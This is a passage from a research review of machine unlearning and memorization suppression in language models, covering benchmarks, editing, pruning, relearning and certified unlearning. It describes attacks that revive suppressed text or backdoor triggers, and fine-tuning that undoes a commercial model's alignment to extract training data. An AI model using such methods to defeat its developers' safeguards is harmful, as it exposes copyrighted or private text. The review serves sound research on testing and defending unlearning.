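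Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier with nearly unrelated examples, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while with NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent and loses this advantage.

Slower damage still harms the model, so developers usually add a retain set, a sample of text that the model should continue to handle well. They can train on it with the ordinary loss, or penalize the model when its predictions on that text drift from those of the original model. In the TOFU experiments, training on retained text also improved the forgetting, because the model's answers about forgotten authors became more like those of the retrained reference. The researchers suspect that the retained text preserves sentence patterns while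 NPO targets the facts, so the model answers fluently but wrongly, as one would expect from a model that had never read about the author. Giving the retained text too much weight made the forgetting worse again.

### Separate scores for wording, facts and traces

A model that recites nothing may still answer questions about a book's plot, or its probabilities may reveal that it was trained on the book. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore scored recitation, knowledge of the content and signs of training separately in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning. They fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on BBC news articles and another on the *Harry Potter* books, with related text to retain in each case. They then applied eight unlearning methods and compared the results with models that had never trained on the text to be forgotten. Because the models learned these texts through fine-tuning,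 the scores may not carry over to passages learned in pretraining.

The verbatim score gives a model the start of a passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the original, using Rouge-L. The knowledge score measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to questions about the text. For privacy leakage, the researchers ran a membership inference test on forgotten texts and on similar texts that the model had never seen. If $A_u$ is the test's score for the unlearned model and $A_r$ its score for the retrained reference, then

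$$\text{leakage} = 100 \times \frac{A_u - A_r}{A_r}$$

In this version of the test, a score near 0 means that the forgotten texts look more familiar to the model than unseen ones, and a score near 1 means that they look less familiar. The target for leakage is therefore zero, and a large value in either direction gives the forgotten texts away. These are some of the results for the news articles:

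| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO, also trained on retained text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

Without a retain set, both methods ruined the model. With one, NPO reduced verbatim recall to 1.2, which is too low, since the reference scored 20.8. A model never trained on an article will still predict some of its words correctly, and the unlearned model predicted fewer than that. Its leakage score was 105.8. Since the reference's membership score was 0.47, the unlearned model's was about 0.97, so someone could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly by the abnormally low probability the model gave them.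 The model also still answered many questions about them.

NPO can also fail in the other direction, by removing too little. On the *Harry Potter* books, NPO with retained text scored 0.0 on verbatim recall but −30.8 on leakage, so the books were still detectable as training data. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of the news test in which the same combination scored 33.7 on verbatim recall and −86.0 on leakage, compared with 1.2 and 105.8 before. The results evidently depend heavily on the training setup.

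Their own method works on attention, the part of a network that determines which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. They made a copy of the model whose attention is spread more evenly over the earlier tokens, which hurts its recall of specific facts more than its grammar. They then trained the original model to imitate this copy on the forget set. On the *Harry Potter* books, verbatim recall fell from 99.7 to 4.9, while knowledge of the retained text fell less, from 69.1 to 58.9. But leakage barely moved, from −57.3 to −52.3, so a membership test could still recognize the books nearly as well as before.

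In practice, developers also have to handle new removal requests over time. Lee and colleagues found that performance on retained text fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and tended to fall further with each of four successive requests.

### Editing neurons and weights

Training against a forget set can change every weight in the model. Editing is meant to limit the damage by changing only the parts that produce a particular memorized passage.

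Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit neurons in the feed-forward layers. The output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $a_i$ is how active neuron $i$ is on the current text and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that raises the scores of some next tokens and lowers others. Switching a neuron off would remove everything it contributes, including to unrelated text. The researchers instead change $v_i$ so that it stops favoring the memorized token, while disturbing the scores of all other tokens as little as possible.

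An edit can't adjust one token's score in isolation, because the vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Only a fraction $c$ of the requested change takes effect, and $c$ depends on the token. With the paper's settings, an edit multiplies a neuron's contribution to the memorized token's score by $1-21c$. For a token with $c = 0.2$, the factor is −3.2, so the neuron lowers the score instead of raising it. For one with $c = 0.02$, the factor is 0.58, so the neuron still raises the score, but by less. When the researchers edited only one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical $c$ below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43 percent of those at 0.20 or above. Their main method therefore looks for the positions in a passage where an edit will have the most effect.

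They tested it on 634 passages for which OLMo-7B, an open model from Ai2, reproduced a 20-token continuation at least approximately. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs came close to the original. With up to five edits per passage, 24.45 percent of the passages remained recoverable, and with up to 20 edits, 2.05 percent did. Scores on broad benchmarks hardly changed when the researchers restored the original weights between passages. But in other contexts that called for the same tokens, up to five edits disrupted 19 percent of the model's predictions, and up to 20 disrupted 53 percent. For example, if a memorized sentence contains an unusual surname, the edited model may have trouble producing that surname elsewhere.

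The damage grew as edits accumulated. It was measured by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, for which lower is better. After 50 passages with up to five edits each, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages it had risen by 53 on average, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the requests. The score on HellaSwag fell by 15 percentage points. REVS, an earlier method that makes about 376 edits per passage, raised perplexity by only 2.1 after the same 100 requests but left 26 percent of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7 percent for the new method. On three other models, REVS suppressed more than the new method did, so neither method is a safe default.

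*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a weight edit that doesn't need a list of passages to remove. Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its weights move in a given direction. The edit removes directions that matter little across ordinary text, since these are more likely to store particular sequences. In one published sample, the original model continues a number series with 018, 028 and 038, and the edited model writes 019, 029 and 039, which would count as a success under an exact-match test. Another editing method in the same set of samples stops some recitations by making the model write "measure" over and over, so output quality needs to be measured along with recitation counts.

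### Pruning attention heads

An attention layer has many heads, each of which selects information from earlier tokens in its own way. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for heads they could remove from a model without making it worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They attached a switch to every head and trained only the switches, with a penalty for each head left on.

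In GPT-2 XL, this turned off 729 of 1,200 heads. When given 32 tokens from known memorized sequences, the model recited the next 32 for 473 sequences, down from 5,540. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Turning off the same number of heads at random cut recitation to 330 sequences but raised perplexity to 147, so the choice of heads kept the model usable. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, turning off 374 of 1,024 heads cut recitation from 20,000 sequences to 3,500 and also improved perplexity slightly.

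It would be surprising if removing 61 percent of a model's attention heads did no harm. The researchers chose the heads using Wikipedia text and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text, so perplexity may have improved only because the model became specialized for Wikipedia. They did not test skills such as factual recall or reasoning over long documents.

The pruned model also still seems to distinguish memorized text from other text. In GPT-2 XL, pruning halved the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens on memorized sequences, from 7.68 to 3.86, but the gap on other text was only 1.76. A gap of 3.86 makes the top token about 47 times as probable as the runner-up, compared with about 6 times for a gap of 1.76. Pruning also leaves the heads' weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can turn the heads back on.

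### Steering and bottlenecks

Some methods leave all the original weights alone and interfere with the model's internal activity while it writes. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), Zhang, Shang and Li intervene only at positions where the model seems to be reciting. To find such positions in advance, they compare the model with a reference that has seen the passages less, such as an early checkpoint of the same model:

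$$\omega_t = \log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

The value is near zero for a common phrase, because both models expect it, and large for a memorized phone number. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of positions accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the sum of all positive values, which is a good reason not to intervene at every position.

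From the activity at these positions, the researchers calculate a direction $u$ for detecting recall and a direction $v$ for disrupting it. During generation, the program checks the model's internal state $h$ at one layer. If $|u^\top h|$ exceeds a threshold, it replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - \beta\,(u^\top h)\,v$$

and otherwise does nothing. The reference model is no longer needed at this stage.

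In Pythia 6.9B, steering cut the share of test passages recited from 89.31 to 6.96 percent, but perplexity rose from 19.46 to 29.15. This means the average probability of the correct token fell from about 5.1 to 3.4 percent, a substantial loss for a method meant to leave most positions alone. Requiring two detections in a row made interventions rarer and did less damage to prediction, but it also suppressed recitation less. A Qwen2.5 7B model fine-tuned on personal records, each repeated eight times, still recited 84 percent of the records under ordinary steering and all of them under the stricter rule.

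In *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) inserted a new layer just before the model turns its internal state into token probabilities. During training, the layer adds noise and is penalized for passing on detailed information, so it should keep the general meaning and lose exact wording. They trained only this layer, on reasoning exercises, and compared it with an ordinary added layer trained on the same data.

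In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of passages from *Animal Farm* with an extraction probability of at least 0.001 fell from 1,506 to 502 with the ordinary layer and to 106 with the bottleneck, so most of the reduction came from adding and training a layer of either kind. Adding a layer also caused most of the drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score fell from 64.0 to 60.0 with the ordinary layer and to 59.8 with the bottleneck. The number of extractable passages fell less for *Crime and Punishment*, where 957 of 1,432 remained. The original model is intact, so someone with the weights can remove the new layer and recover the memorized passages. El Zein and colleagues therefore describe their result as reduced extractability rather than removal.

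### Choosing the forget set

Most of these experiments begin with an exact list of passages to suppress. A songwriter who complains to a developer can supply the lyrics, but not a list of every page in the training data that quotes them. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched training data for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching text in at least 147 documents in an OLMo model's mid-training data. Across several collections, the lyrics appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Runs of 25 words that also occur in the mid-training data cover 56 percent of the song.

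A work may quote older text. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" came out after the OLMo data was collected, but about 20 percent of its lyrics already appear there in runs of seven words, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A forget set that includes every match would therefore target the poem as well.

The researchers built a benchmark from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. For each model, they picked 50 works that it could partly recite and tried to suppress those without affecting its recall of the others. They built forget sets in several ways, including an ordinary keyword search of the training data. As a check, they also built one from the exact passages used in the test, which no real developer could do in advance. The table shows averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and UNDIAL trains a model to imitate its own predictions with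 the unwanted tokens made less likely.

| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works | Change in general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Exact test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

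With the same forget set, suppression ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on the method. Whenever suppression was strong, it also affected most of the untargeted works. This happened even with a perfect list of passages, so better searching alone won't solve the problem. General benchmarks can miss this side effect entirely, as the last row shows.

Jha and colleagues suspect that different works depend on overlapping text in the training data. Or the models may have learned to avoid recitation in general, as they did under ParaPO. If so, a drop in recitation of one song is weak evidence of what happened to its stored lyrics. A developer who wants less recitation overall might welcome this side effect, but it would be a nuisance in a model people use to quote laws or scripture.

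### Different tests, different results

A method's apparent success also depends on how hard researchers try to extract the text. Under greedy decoding on OLMo-7B, REVS left 12.62 percent of passages recoverable, slightly fewer than the 14.51 percent left by the newer editing method. When Hakimi and colleagues added beam search and random sampling, the figures rose to 32.02 percent for REVS and 24.45 percent for the newer method.

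Prompt length had an even larger effect on the bottleneck's measured results. With 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations, the bottleneck reduced the number of passages extractable from Llama 3.1 8B for *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* from 15 to one, or by 93 percent. With 80-token prompts and 20-token continuations, it reduced the number from 320 to 163, or by 49 percent. A developer could report either percentage for the same model and book.

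All these recitation figures measure what a model produced, or would probably produce, from particular prompts. They show that a developer can make chosen passages much less likely to appear in a model's output under the conditions tested, sometimes with tolerable harm to the rest of the model. None of the tests trained the changed model further to see whether the passages return.

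## Whether unlearned text is gone

An unlearned passage is gone only if the model matches one retrained without that passage in its outputs, in the information its hidden layers hold, and in how much further training it needs before it recites the passage. Most unlearning studies check only the outputs.

### Same outputs, different hidden layers

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, proved that no score based on outputs alone can show that training data are gone. They take any model that passes an output test, add the original model's internal features to its last hidden layer, and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The enlarged model gives the same output as before for every input, so it passes the same test, but it still contains those features. Further training can make the weights nonzero and put the features back to use. *Erased, but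 Not Gone* (2026) proves a similar result for models whose outputs match those of a retrained reference.

Nobody would build such a model by accident, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 unlearning methods on small image classifiers, which had to forget the handwritten digit 3. To look inside the networks they used probes, simple linear models that try to read something off a hidden layer, such as whether a picture shows a 3. A probe can partly succeed even on a network that never saw a 3, because a 3 resembles other digits. The researchers therefore trained five reference networks without any 3s and defined the ProbeGap of a model $f$ at layer $\ell$ as

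$$\mathrm{ProbeGap}_\ell(f) = |R_\ell(f) - \bar R_\ell|$$

where $R_\ell(f)$ is the probe's score and $\bar R_\ell$ is its average over the retrained networks. The spread among those five gives a band of normal values. A score above the band means that the method left information behind, and a score below it means that the method erased more than retraining would.

Almost every method brought accuracy on 3s down to 0.6 percent or less. One of these methods only deleted the output for the digit 3 and left every hidden layer unchanged. Gradient-based methods also left too much information to fall within the band, while edits that deleted directions from a layer left too little. No approximate method fell within the band on every probe.

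The researchers then tested how quickly a behavior returns after it has been edited out. They stamped 1 percent of the training photographs with a trigger and changed their labels, so that the network learned to mislabel any picture with the trigger. Editing one layer lowered the trigger's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent, depending on the type of trigger. After an edit of the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 stamped pictures brought one trigger's success rate back to 97 percent. The same step left the rate at 1 to 2 percent in a network that had never learned the trigger. The stamped pictures do teach the trigger, but their much smaller effect on this second network shows that the edit had only suppressed it.

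These experiments included no language models, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in small ones in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's token probabilities in both languages until the two almost agreed, which is about the best any unlearning method based on outputs could achieve. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference. A model trained from random weights to imitate the same reference learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

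### Choosing the reference

Many different models could serve as the retrained reference because, as Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale*, deleting some examples changes how the rest are grouped into batches, which random numbers the program uses and how it rounds. Comparing against a range of retrained models addresses this, but each one requires a full training run.

The order of training matters too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two linear models that learned the same datasets in opposite orders. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies some of the differences between them, so a difference that grows by 10 percent per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up close to the same reference.

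Yu and colleagues observed a similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned the dataset of refusals to harmful requests. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also train on retained text. Still, the result suggests that unlearning benchmarks may not show how well a method works on a passage from early in pretraining, because they usually fine-tune a model on a text immediately before unlearning it.

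### How harmless text brings a passage back

The most direct evidence about a passage comes from Hu, Fu and colleagues' *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until the model had memorized it, and then unlearned the excerpt. Next they fine-tuned the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, which GPT-4 had written and which contained no text from the excerpt. To measure recall, they took 15 chunks of 80 words, gave the model the first half of each and compared its continuation with the original.

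Unlearning had greatly reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the novel. Training on the character facts raised it again, especially in models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, and some continuations reproduced the novel verbatim. General facts about Hermione don't contain 40 words of J. K. Rowling's prose, so the model must have retained the wording. But the test covers only one excerpt, and the published comparison doesn't include a model that was never fine-tuned on that excerpt. The novel may also have been in Llama 2's pretraining data, so some of the recovered text could come from pretraining.

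Hu and colleagues explain the recovery with a smaller experiment. They trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. When they fine-tuned it on lists that broke off after "Anthony", it began to add "Mark" again, although the new lists never contained that name. Unlearning had made both names less probable but had not broken the link between them. After 17 steps of fine-tuning, recovery depended strongly on how often the pair had been repeated:

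| Repetitions of the pair | Prompts on which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

If passages behave in the same way, the ones with many copies in the training data will be the easiest to revive.

Most other relearning experiments try to recover a fact or a name, which may not behave like a long passage. This difference appears with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the forget set. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous abilities that RMU suppressed. Hu and colleagues easily retrained an RMU model to answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences again.

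### Sentence structure and shared topics

Hu and colleagues chose text related to the forgotten material, and a later benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm that a shared topic drives recovery. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that BLUR's comparison was unfair because its fine-tuning sets differed in size, so one pass over a larger set gave the model more weight updates. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best recovery at any step, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the character.

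They then separated topic from sentence structure using TOFU's invented authors. The model had to forget ten of them, and the test was whether it could still give an author's full name when told the place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two sentences as

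$$1-\frac{\text{character edits needed to turn one into the other}}{\text{length of the longer one}}$$

Average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set about different authors. Training on the more similar set consistently recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the forgotten authors recovered no names, although these questions often contained the names the model had to produce. A few updates on questions about different authors restored them. Since the forgotten authors are invented, the model could not have learned their names in pretraining.

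Yoon and colleagues compared the gradients to find out why. In the unlearned model, training on the similarly worded questions pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers. The direction was much less similar for questions about the same authors. They also measured the loss separately for the stock phrase that opens each answer ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself. Unlearning had mainly lowered the probability of the stock phrase. Fine-tuning on other answers with the same opening restored that phrase, and the name followed it, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

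To address this, they had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the model couldn't meet the objective by suppressing a single template. This lowered the similarity between the forget set and the similarly worded questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied set, none of the fine-tuning they tried brought the names back. Forgetting also took fewer steps and did less damage. The overlap between the model's answers about retained authors and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original questions.

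The remedy is harder to apply to a page of a novel. A name can appear in many sentences, but for a memorized passage the model has to forget the exact wording, which a paraphrase replaces. A developer could still vary the prompts and the text around the passage. The template explanation also fits formulaic text, such as licenses and form letters, better than literary prose.

Good output scores don't guarantee that unlearning will withstand further fine-tuning. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on part of TOFU, where the next best of eight methods scored 0.83, but its performance still got worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. This fine-tuning teaches the forgotten text again, so even a model retrained without that text would pick up some of it.

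### Retraining and faster ways to do it

Retraining without the passage is the surest way to remove it, but it costs as much as the original training and works only if the developer finds every copy. In the trigger experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assumed that the developer knew of 10 percent of the stamped pictures. After retraining without those pictures, the triggers still worked 76 to 100 percent of the time, because the model learned them again from the other 90 percent. A developer who found only 15 of the 147 documents quoting a song would have the same problem.

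Abdullah X tried to save time by replaying only part of a training run. The original run has to save checkpoints and record every batch, random seed and learning rate. After a deletion request, the program returns to the last checkpoint before the model first saw the unwanted text and repeats the rest of the run with that text contributing nothing. In a test on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a random 5 percent of the examples deleted, every parameter matched that of a separate run that used the same schedule without the deleted examples. The test covered further training of an existing model on a single GPU, not pretraining from scratch, and the method works only if the developer kept the required checkpoints and records.

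It also saves little training when the unwanted text is scattered. If $m$ copies occur at random points in a run, the first is on average $1/(m+1)$ of the way through, so the program has to repeat an average of $m/(m+1)$ of the run. That is half the run for one copy and more than 99 percent for 147 copies.

Sharded training, known as SISA, splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions, so deleting a text requires retraining only the models whose parts contained it. On a single classification layer, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a speedup of 4 to 14 times over full retraining. Using more parts makes deletion faster, but *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that it also increases the computing resources needed to train and run the model, and lowers its quality. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers such schemes rarely practical for modern language models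 because they need special training software and far more storage. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most existing schemes divide the data used to further train a pretrained model, so they can't remove anything learned in pretraining. Copies of a text also reduce the savings, since with 147 copies placed at random among 20 parts, there is only about a 1 percent chance that any part escapes retraining.

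Some simple models allow fast and exact deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used fixed, hand-designed image features and computed the remaining weights from sums over the training data. To delete a picture, they subtracted its contribution from the sums and recomputed the weights. The result matched retraining, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests, but the models correctly classified only 49 percent of the pictures in a standard test. A language model's weights come from a long series of updates, each depending on the ones before, so there is no sum from which to subtract a passage's contribution.

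Even when deletion is exact, someone who has the model from both before and after can identify the deleted records. In a test on small models, an attack with access to both versions scored 0.95 at identifying 250 deleted records, where guessing would score 0.5. This is a risk for open-weight models because people keep copies of the old version.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning replaces an exact match with a mathematical bound like the one in differential privacy. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $U$ the unlearning procedure, $D$ the data and $F$ the forget set. For every set $S$ of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

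$$\Pr[U(A(D))\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\bar A(D\setminus F)\in S]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two sides exchanged. Here $\bar A$ is a procedure that never uses the forget set. Later training that doesn't use the forget set cannot weaken this bound, for the same reason that it cannot weaken differential privacy. A certificate would therefore rule out most of the recovery that harmless fine-tuning causes in ordinary unlearned models, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small.

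Most earlier certificates assumed a loss function with a simple shape, or at least a smooth one, and some required a single best solution. Neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed them by adding noise. Their method shortens the list of all the model's weights, treated as one vector, to a length of at most $C_0$. It then fine-tunes on retained data for $T$ steps with learning rate $\gamma$, clips each gradient to length $C_1$ and adds random noise to every weight. Without an extra term that shrinks the weights, a sufficient noise variance is

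$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2$$

The method would be hard to use on a language model under this formula. With $\varepsilon=1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$, 10,000 steps and the best choice of learning rate, $\sigma$ is about $0.2\,C_0$ for each weight. In a billion-parameter model, the noise from one step would be more than 6,000 times as long as the weight vector. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice and report good results on smaller networks, but the total noise still grows with the number of weights.

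*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reports that noisy fine-tuning often causes a sharp drop in accuracy that later training can't fully reverse. It proposes adding noise to one block of weights at a time. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats certified unlearning for deployed large models as a goal.

The certificate is also weaker than its name suggests. Koloskova and colleagues define $\bar A$ as training without the forget set and then applying the same noisy fine-tuning, so the bound compares two noisy models, and both might be useless. The bound also covers only the text listed in the forget set, so the fine-tuning can teach the model any copy that remains in the retained data.

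### Distilling into a fresh network

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the Korean experiment, a student with random starting weights learned the reference model's behavior without acquiring a hidden advantage in Korean. Lee and colleagues then replaced this ideal teacher with a model that had learned Korean and then unlearned it. Its students learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher relearned it, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean. The same approach worked for multiplication and division, though less well when the teacher had unlearned them poorly.

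Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower but repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, at 60 to 80 percent of the computing cost.

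The results were weaker on a realistic model, Gemma 2 2B. In tests with questions about dangerous biology and hacking, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

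These experiments all removed a language or a skill, but two other studies measured how verbatim text passes from teacher to student. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web texts, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter student to match its token probabilities on the same texts. The student completed 0.07 percent of them exactly, compared with 0.17 percent for a model of the same size trained on the texts in the ordinary way. The teacher had memorized 1,955 texts the ordinary small model had not, and the student picked up only 18 of them. A student trained on text the teacher wrote, instead of on its probabilities, picked up 2.7 times as many.

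*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) found the opposite in translation models. The student models were trained on the teacher's translations instead of the original ones, yet they produced 3.4 percent more exact matches with the original training data than ordinary models of the same size. On a stricter measure of extraction, the increase was 57 percent. Distillation can therefore pass on text that the teacher still reproduces, so unlearning before distillation has to work well.

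None of the teachers in these two studies had unlearned anything, and nobody appears to have distilled a model that had unlearned particular passages and then tested whether the passages return. One advantage of distillation here is that a student that imitates the teacher's probabilities never trains directly on the next word of a text. If the teacher reliably avoids a passage, a copy that the developer missed in the training data might do little harm, whereas in ordinary retraining the model would learn the passage again from that copy.

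### Unlearning methods that resist relearning

Other researchers try to make unlearning itself harder to reverse. One explanation for rapid relearning is that NPO leaves the model at a point where a small change in its weights undoes the forgetting. Sharpness-aware training therefore calculates the forget loss $\ell$ at nearby weights where it is worse:

$$\ell_{\text{SAM}}(\theta)=\ell\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert}\right)$$

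The number $\rho$ sets how far away those weights are. To lower this loss, the model has to forget throughout a small neighborhood of weights, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes as protection against relearning and manipulative prompts. But in Lee and colleagues' tests on Korean and arithmetic, the protection weakened markedly as relearning continued, and UNDO resisted relearning better.

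Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B mainly altered the few internal directions that accounted for most of the variation in the model's activity on the forget set. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. In their simplified theory, the share of the change reversed along a direction after $T$ steps is about $1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variation along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By this formula, when relearning has reversed 95 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variation.

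Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the loss calculation, so unlearning has to use the remaining ones. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update. To test resistance to relearning, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on 80 percent of the forgotten facts about hacking and asked about the other 20 percent. The original model had answered 57.6 percent correctly, and guessing would give about 25 percent.

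| Method | Correct after unlearning | Correct after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU helped little on its own, but combined with CIR it kept most of the facts from returning, and the MMLU score fell only from 65.1 to 64.7. Without a retrained reference model, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gain came from information the model had retained, because training on 80 percent of a subject could also help a model with no earlier training on it.

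Xiao and colleagues tested only facts, but their approach might also suit passages. The loss-curvature edit is based on the assumption that particular sequences are stored mainly in directions that matter little to ordinary text. If that is right, unlearning that mainly changes the dominant directions would leave those sequences largely intact.

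## How fine-tuning an aligned model brings recall back

Harmless fine-tuning can also bring back memorized text that developers never tried to make the model unlearn. Ordinary post-training makes a chat model recite much less memorized text than its base model, and further training on other data can partly undo that change. This affects commercial models as well as open ones, because companies such as OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their models by uploading examples, then use the modified models without receiving the weights.

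Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, used two methods, one of them fine-tuning, to undo a commercial model's alignment, the post-training that makes it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They recovered thousands of training examples from models including ChatGPT. Cooper, who worked on the study, says Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from it. The researchers counted only matches of at least 50 tokens with text from the model's earlier training.

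So post-training had left those passages in the weights. But the researchers had designed this fine-tuning to turn the assistant back into a program that continues any text, which few customers would want. Later experiments used a more ordinary task.

### Prose from plot summaries

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, first released in March 2026, tested a task that a company might use to build a writing assistant. The researchers cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each one in detail, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into prose. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts only described what happens in the excerpt, unlike those in the standard extraction test.

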